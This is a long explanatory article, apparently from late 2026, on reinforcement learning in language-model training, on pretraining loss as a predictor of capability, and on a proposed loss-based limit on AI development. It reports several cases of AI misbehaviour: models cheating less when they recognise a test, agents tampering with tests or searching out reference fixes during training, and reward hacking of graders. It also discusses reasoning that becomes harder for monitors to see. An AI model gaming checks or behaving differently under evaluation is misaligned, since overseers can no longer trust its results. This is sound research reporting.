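Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. In an experiment from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't correct the audit scores for it.

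In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models might learn to recognise when someone was evaluating them, so a trend towards better behaviour could eventually reverse. They had not seen this happen, and suggested that the models of the time were too poor at recognising evaluations.

Stronger base models may also be harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss fell. Kaplan accepts that this is a risk, but he expects monitoring models to improve too. A stronger base model could improve a model's audit score while making its remaining misbehaviour harder to find.

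If the trend in the four scores continues, a model with a stronger base and the same post-training should score below 2.67. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of capabilities and propensities changing suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment. By November, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than Fable 5.2. Auditing that model would be a fair test of the trend only if its post-training had stayed the same.

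## What changed in training after 2024?

Kaplan's audit compared four models that had gone through the same post-training, but post-training has changed a great deal from one generation to the next. Until 2024, reinforcement learning was mostly a short final stage that used human ratings to make a model's answers more helpful and less harmful. Since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, developers have used far more reinforcement learning, mainly to train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

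### One update of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the new method in unusual detail. DeepSeek's researchers trained the DeepSeek-V3 base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the training algorithm and named the resulting model R1-Zero.

In each update, the model writes several answers to the same question. A program grades every answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running the submitted code on test cases. The algorithm then calculates how each answer did relative to the group:

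advantage = (grade − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the grades spread around their average. Suppose the model writes four answers and gets the grades 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Answer | Grade | Grade minus average | Advantage | Answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | Goes up |
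| B | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Goes down |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Goes down |
| D | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | Goes up |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. In the simplified form that Wu and Tang (2026) give in *From Rebound to Remedy*, it tries to increase the sum of each advantage times the logarithm of that answer's probability. For this group, that sum is

log p(A) − log p(B) − log p(C) + log p(D)

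where p(A) is the probability that the model writes answer A word for word. Every token in A and D gets the same push upwards. If A contains a mistaken step that happened not to spoil the result, the update reinforces that step too.

The size of the push depends on how rare success is. If only one of the four answers were right, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 report on its reasoning model of the same name, the company samples 128 answers per question and trains only on questions the model gets right 10% to 80% of the time.

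DeepSeek's full formula also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. But the researchers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting the total.

R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had trained it on examples of checking its work.

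At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the typical answer length jumped. Extending the curve from the first 8,000 steps would not have predicted the jump, because it came from a change in the settings.

The grader affects the update only through the grade it gives. The program from the earlier example, which recognises three test lists and returns stored answers, earns the same grade as a program that can sort, so the update reinforces it just as strongly. DeepSeek graded reasoning problems with fixed rules because it had found that models learn to exploit neural-network graders. When the researchers used such a grader to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. They then limited such graders to the last 400 steps of R1's final stage.

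### Training agents

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a database. To train programming agents, Microsoft starts with a real software project as it was just before a human developer fixed a known problem. The model gets a description of the problem and a sealed-off copy of the project. It can read and edit files or run commands, and it sees the output of each action before choosing the next. The attempt ends when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps, text or time.

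A grader then runs tests on the finished project. The model's version must pass the tests that failed before the human developer's fix and passed after it, as well as those that passed both before and after. The algorithm compares each attempt's grade with those of other attempts at the same task, as in the four-answer example, and gives every token the model wrote in that attempt the same advantage. Microsoft sometimes adds an AI judge's opinion of how the model approached the task. Without that opinion, a careful repair and a lucky guess receive the same grade if they leave the project in the same state.

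An agent also has more ways to get a good grade without doing the work. When Microsoft AI checked attempts during training, it found models searching the internet and the project's stored history for the original fix, and tampering with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. It acknowledges that some ways of cheating remain, such as altering the testing software.

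Building these tasks takes a lot of data and work. Microsoft started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, narrowed them to 4.87 million linked to a reported problem, and could turn 265,617 of those into reliable training tasks.

Agentic training gives the model much less feedback per token than pretraining does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of pretraining text supplies about three bits of information for most of the training run. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit, which may come only after 10,000 tokens of reasoning or a million tokens of work by an agent. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and partial credit can raise them. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks developers choose, with less spillover to other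 tasks than pretraining had. If so, good results on one benchmark are now a weaker guide to performance on untested tasks.

Microsoft found that training a model on mathematics and science problems also improved its work with software and tools, but training it on agentic tasks did not affect its performance in mathematics and science.

### Reasoning length as a setting

Users can also choose how much computation a reasoning model uses to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, can answer with extended thinking off or with a budget of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, using the same parameters each time. In Epoch AI's comparison, larger budgets tended to bring larger gains. Another way to use more computation is to have the model answer a question several times and take the most common result, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training.

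*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* puts the cost of running OpenAI's o3 at its highest compute setting at about $3,000 for a single puzzle from the ARC-AGI reasoning test. Such a model's score varies with the setting, so any forecast of its performance has to specify which setting is used.

### How much computation went to reinforcement learning?

Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers have released only scattered figures since then. Epoch AI's estimates in the table come from that article and *How far can reasoning models scale?*, except for the two "under 20%" figures, which come from Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors. The tenfold figure for xAI comes from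 Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, and Cursor published the figure for its own programming model, Composer 2.5.

| Change of model | Disclosed by the developer | Estimated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (2024) | No amount | Under 20% more training computation in total |
| o1 to o3 (2024–2025) | A chart with a tenfold increase in training computation | The chart probably counts only reinforcement learning |
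| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 (2025) | 147,000 chip-hours | About 20% of the cost of V3's pretraining |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | No amount | Under 20% more training computation in total |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 (2025) | Ten times as much reinforcement learning | About $500 million to train Grok 4 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (2025) | No amount | Less training computation in total, with more emphasis on post-training |
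| Open base model to Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% of computation on "additional training and RL" | None |

R1 is the best documented case. DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, 41,000 to train R1 and 5,000 to create fine-tuning examples. V3's full training took 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip, according to a DeepSeek statement quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). R1 therefore added about 5% to V3's chip time. It probably added an even smaller percentage to the number of operations, because chips spend more time waiting during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes chips run at 5 to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining.

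The outside estimate of 20% was almost four times too high, even though DeepSeek had published far more than most developers. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could easily be off by as much.

The disclosed figures also don't establish exactly how much of the computation went to reinforcement learning. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, xAI ran Grok 4's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips. That phrase doesn't specify a fraction, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning used half of the computation, and we don't know how long the chips ran. Cursor's 85% is an upper limit on the share of reinforcement learning, because "additional training" probably includes more next-token prediction. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that the previous version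 went through continued pretraining on code before its reinforcement learning.

Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 chips and used up to 4,864 newer ones in a single reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of them just to generate answers. Without the running times, these numbers don't give the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 10^26 figure for its 2026 models doesn't give it either, because it combines both stages.

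In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was spending only a small amount on reinforcement learning and that companies were racing to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI calculated that if computation for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

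Reinforcement learning can have a large effect even when it uses a small share of a model's training computation, and that share can understate its influence. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, though its own reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much computation as its base model's pretraining. But Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by R1, so it also benefited from R1's reinforcement learning, which that figure doesn't include.

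### Did capabilities improve faster?

Progress did speed up when reasoning models arrived, at least in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
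- WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results. They then added more data and repeated the test.

A single straight line forecast progress poorly on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so extending the older line would have predicted much slower progress. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the data don't establish a sudden break.

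WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how developers have been training their models. If so, the faster progress depends on how closely a test resembles the training tasks. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which could make a real change of pace hard to see.

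The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Many changes at once

Epoch AI does not attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning alone. Within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, training models to write out their reasoning, and spending more computation on answers. A trend over time can't separate the effects of these changes, and comparing individual models can only partly do so.

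DeepSeek-V3 and R1 come from the same base model, so they have the same total and active parameter counts and the same pretraining loss. Their scores differ greatly in some areas and hardly at all in others.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
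| MMLU (broad exam) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 68.0% | 63.7% |

DeepSeek attributes R1's modest results on software engineering to a shortage of such tasks in reinforcement learning. The explanation is plausible, but R1 differs from V3 in more than reinforcement learning. Before its first round of reinforcement learning, R1 trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then trained on about 800,000 more examples. For roughly three-quarters of these, an intermediate version had written the reasoning and reached a correct answer. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1 also writes much longer answers. V3 had already learned from an early version of R1, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning training.

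Comparing R1-Zero with the V3 base model comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero was trained without the fine-tuning on examples. That effect is still hard to separate from the effect of longer reasoning. R1-Zero learned to write long answers because they scored better in training, so forcing it to answer briefly would also remove part of what it had learned.

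Outsiders often don't know which base model a developer used for a closed model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of improvement. Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have come from GPT-4.1 instead. If so, the step from o1 to o3 combined a new base model with ten times as much reinforcement learning. The comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet also assumes that they share a base, which Anthropic has suggested but not confirmed.

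Pretraining has also been improving quickly again since early 2026, so the newest generations differ from their predecessors at both stages of training. The training tasks have changed too. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Each environment has its own tasks, tools and grader, any of which can affect what a model learns. Developers publish few of these environments, so outside forecasters can't list everything that changed between two generations.

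## Does pretraining loss still predict what the finished model can do?

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts, so it can be used to separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. Until late 2026, the leading developers mostly kept their figures secret. On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. With these records, outsiders can check whether a better base model led to a more capable finished model.

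It often did. But some of the largest gains of 2024 and 2025 came with almost no change in loss.

### The two loss records

OpenAI measures how well each base model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-4o's loss on this sample is 0.904, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. Code is more predictable than most writing, so these losses are much lower than Chinchilla's.

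GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. Loss then almost stopped falling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, reaching 0.761 in GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 in a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026.

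Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models are better.

Kaplan measured the finished models with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Higher scores are better. The scores are not percentages, and a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

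### Models with the same loss and different scores

机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own test | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

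Suppose a forecaster had known only about GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, and had drawn a straight line through them. GPT-4.5's loss is lower by 0.028 and its score is higher by 10 points, so the slope is

10 / 0.028 ≈ 357 points per unit of loss

The loss of o3 is only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, so the line predicts a score of

127 + 357 × 0.002 ≈ 127.7

The actual score was 149, so the forecast is about 21 points too low. For o1, it is 15.5 points too low.

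This line is only an illustration. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so the data can't show how well it fits, and another pair of models would give a different slope. Extended much further, to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, the line predicts a score of about 178, close to the actual 176.4. The match is probably luck, because the line leaves out everything OpenAI learned about reinforcement learning in the meantime. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by only about 194 points for each unit that loss fell, even with better post-training. The line overstates the effect of lower loss and omits the effect of better post-training, and for this model the two errors happened to cancel.

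The three Claude models show the same problem without a fitted line. Their losses are identical, so the best prediction from loss alone is their average score, 134.5, which is six points too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model introduced extended thinking and brought the largest gain of the three.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is very likely right, but the scores also include the effect of longer reasoning, and the loss record can't separate the two. The loss record also doesn't establish which base model o3 used, because a difference of 0.002 in loss could come from a slightly different base model or from a small difference in measurement.

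According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This means a base model with a low loss can be expected to produce a fairly capable finished model, but a base model with a higher loss may produce a better one if it gets enough reinforcement learning.

### Where loss still predicts capability

The relationship looks much better among Anthropic's 2026 models. The figures again come from 机器之心.

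| Claude model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rises at every step down the table except one. A straight line fitted to these seven models from 2026 explains about 90% of the variation in their scores, and each 0.01 reduction in loss goes with a gain of about 5.6 points. But the line predicts a score of about 155 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the same company released in early 2025, and that is 15 points too high.

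Loss may also explain less of the models' performance than the good fit suggests. The models with lower losses are mostly newer, so they probably had better post-training as well. With only seven models and both changes happening over the same few months, there is no reliable way to tell how much each contributed.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, addressed this problem with a larger and more varied group. The study covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model and fitted a formula for the finished model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index:

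score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c is the improvement per year among models whose base models have the same loss. The estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75%.

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss remains a useful predictor when combined with a release date. But the date is a proxy for everything else that improved over time, including post-training and longer reasoning. The formula can't separate the effects of these improvements, and it adds a constant 6.9 points a year, which is accurate only if they improve steadily. GPT-4o and o1 came out within months of each other, so this increase would account for only a few of the 15.5 points between them. The formula's error for o3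 was 21 points, which is about 15 months of progress at Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier.

Ivanov repeated the analysis in several ways, and 52% stayed within the error bars each time, though the estimate changed more when the analysis included only one developer's models. It is unclear whether the result applies to closed models. Developers of open models often fine-tune on the outputs of stronger models, as Nvidia did with R1's reasoning. This could raise scores at a given pretraining loss, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

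Pretraining loss seems to be a better guide to what a finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that the two are strongly correlated. This makes sense because a base model has to predict each token without first writing out its reasoning. A new design could still change this relationship. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, and draganover argues that such designs can further increase what a model does without visible reasoning.

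### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The factor is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

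The Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up by nearly the same factor in 2026, and 机器之心 reports that METR's analysis found the same. The mismatch went the other way in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began growing 90% faster in April of that year, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing.

Comparing one company's loss with the whole industry's best score is a little unfair, but OpenAI seems to have driven much of that earlier acceleration. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the index down by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's had a similar doubling in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both doublings and took effect later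 at Anthropic.

METR has a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It estimated that progress on AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and thought AI help with research was probably responsible for much of the gain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR had no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

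*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the change in OpenAI's loss. It argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from about that time, as the result of two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another large training run. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

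OpenAI's figures give gw's account some support. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the flat years that followed look more unusual than the later fall. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of METR's recent rate.

Forecasts depend heavily on which rate continues. Pachocki discusses losses of 0.68 to 0.70 as an extrapolation. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in about two to four months at the recent rate, or in about nine to fifteen months at the long-run average.

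The change in slope could also be partly a measurement problem. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data. Ord has also pointed out that OpenAI tests on code, and that training for newer models emphasizes code more. Their loss could therefore fall faster on code than on other text.

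Ivanov's results make this second worry less serious. Losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text were strongly correlated across the open models, and using one rather than another made little difference to the 52% estimate. That doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's test, which outsiders can't repeat.

Losses are also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that equally capable models can have very different losses if they use different vocabularies. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.90. If the second has a larger vocabulary and needs only 900 tokens, its average is 1.00. Researchers can correct for this by averaging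 over characters or bytes instead, and Ivanov adjusted the open models' losses to remove the effect.

OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for the change. If it doesn't, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the published figures show. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 should still hold, since all four use the larger vocabulary. The switch also came almost two years too early to explain the change in slope in 2026.

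Anthropic's record is the best available check because it comes from different models and different test data. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026. The second rate includes unreleased models and would be lower without them. So pretraining progress probably sped up at both companies, but a sevenfold acceleration may be specific to OpenAI and its failed runs.

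Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also asks for the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a proposal for slowing AI development. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He didn't announce an agreement or a specific limit.

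According to 机器之心, he gives several reasons for using loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it doesn't reach its limit as quickly as ordinary benchmark scores. It may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers also know it before reinforcement learning begins, when they can still decide what to do with the base model.

The warning would be rather vague. According to Aubard, Pachocki himself doesn't know what abilities would appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or how low the loss on this test can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a fair objection to using loss to forecast particular dangers, but a weaker objection to the proposed limit, since a developer might sensibly slow down because it doesn't know what comes next.

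One of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that a limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Ivanov's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train partly on a different objective, or leave the test data in a format that the model isn't used to. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. In his extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Hiding ability on a broad capability index would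 be harder, because the developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He supports this objection with the audit of four Claude models. Developers could even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

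If Ivanov's rough estimate is right and progress at a fixed loss is 52% as fast as overall progress, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown could be smaller, because researchers who could no longer work on pretraining would probably work on post-training instead. Ivanov doesn't consider this a decisive argument against the proposed limit, since halving the speed of progress might still be worthwhile. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that loss leaves out at least half of what matters but is still worth publishing.

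Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. This would cover much of what loss leaves out, but developers can take most of these measurements only after reinforcement learning, when the model already has whatever abilities and habits it learned from that training.

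## Who predicted that reinforcement learning would bring agents' failures to language models?

Before 2025, several researchers predicted that language models would learn to exploit their graders. Reinforcement learning had long produced agents that exploited mistakes in their scoring, and these researchers expected the same from language models once developers used it to train them on results. None of them relied on a curve fitted to smaller language models. Others thought that language models had escaped the problem, or that the danger was exaggerated. Some of these forecasts are specific enough to check against what happened.

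### Agents before language models

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, of systems that exploited the wording of their objectives. The list includes reward hacking and similar behavior but leaves out solutions that are merely poor. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares such systems to a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's.

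In one example from the list, an agent practised a shooting game inside a neural network's imitation of the game. It learned to move in ways that exploited errors in the imitation. In some runs the monsters never fired, and fireballs that had started to form went out. The list is good evidence that many kinds of training produce such tricks, but it can't show how often, because people send Krakovna the examples they find striking.

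In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how the problem changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulations: traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a flawed reward, then scored it by the true reward, which measured what they wanted. They varied the agents' number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

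In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In one of these cases, the agents controlled a car trying to join a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents joined the highway and slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

Some made-up numbers show why this pays. Suppose 20 cars slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let one more car in. The average speed of the 21 cars is then 20. If the last car stays on the ramp, the average is

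(20 × 25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 23.8

The reward goes up, although one passenger never arrives.

In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. Testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues concluded that extending trends is not enough to ensure safety. They also expected that, without countermeasures, reward hacking would become more pronounced as developers used more resources.

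The flawed rewards were mostly not very bad ones. In most of the cases they correlated positively with the true reward, and agents exploited them anyway. But these were small networks that each learned one task from scratch, and in four of the nine cases the true reward didn't fall at all. When the researchers rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving with as few shots as possible, the larger agents mostly became better pilots, and their game scores rose too. (A few found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

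### Language models as predictors

None of this seemed to apply to GPT-3. A base model learns by predicting text that already exists, and the next token is the same whatever the model predicts. Because its predictions don't affect the world, training can't reinforce them for their effects, and the model has no result it could fake to get a better grade.

This looked like the kind of AI that Holden Karnofsky, who later led the funder Open Philanthropy, had described in the early 2010s. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but doesn't drive the car.

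The pseudonymous writer janus gave the fullest account of language models as predictors in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). On this view, a model trained only to predict text is a simulator. It can continue a villain's speech, a saint's diary or a weather report, and nothing in its training favours one character's goals over another's. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains that earlier writers had spent years comparing the safety of other designs, such as agents that pursue a goal, and that GPT was none of these. janus thought simulators could still do harm, since they can simulate a dangerous character.

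In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed making powerful models safer by using them only to predict what trustworthy people would write. They thought prediction was the easiest goal to train into a model reliably, because once a model knows a lot about the world, "predict the next token" takes much less extra information to specify than "satisfy human preferences". Understanding its own situation also helps a model only slightly in pretraining, and a model would need that understanding to deceive its developers. They warned that reinforcement learning could change this.

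Hubinger and colleagues considered two ways reinforcement learning might change a model that predicts text. The model might remain a predictor, but of the kind of text that scores well. Or it might become an agent that produces whatever scores well, because training keeps the parts it had used to predict goal-directed people and removes the rest. They considered the first possibility "plausible, but uncertain".

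The best argument for the first possibility comes from a mathematical result by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. Developers often penalise a model for drifting away from its base model during reinforcement learning. If training runs to completion, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

base probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. This is the form of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence.

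Suppose a task is so hard that honest attempts always fail and score 0, while cheating scores 1, and the base model cheats 1% of the time. Under the formula, the trained model cheats 2.7% of the time if β = 1 and 99.6% of the time if β = 0.1. Both trained models are updated predictors in the formal sense, so the result does not settle how often a model will cheat.

Developers can also weaken the penalty by replacing the copy of the model from which they measure drift, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps when training R1-Zero. If training ran to completion between replacements, ten stages at β = 1 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training stops well short of completion, which itself limits the drift.

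### Warnings about training on results

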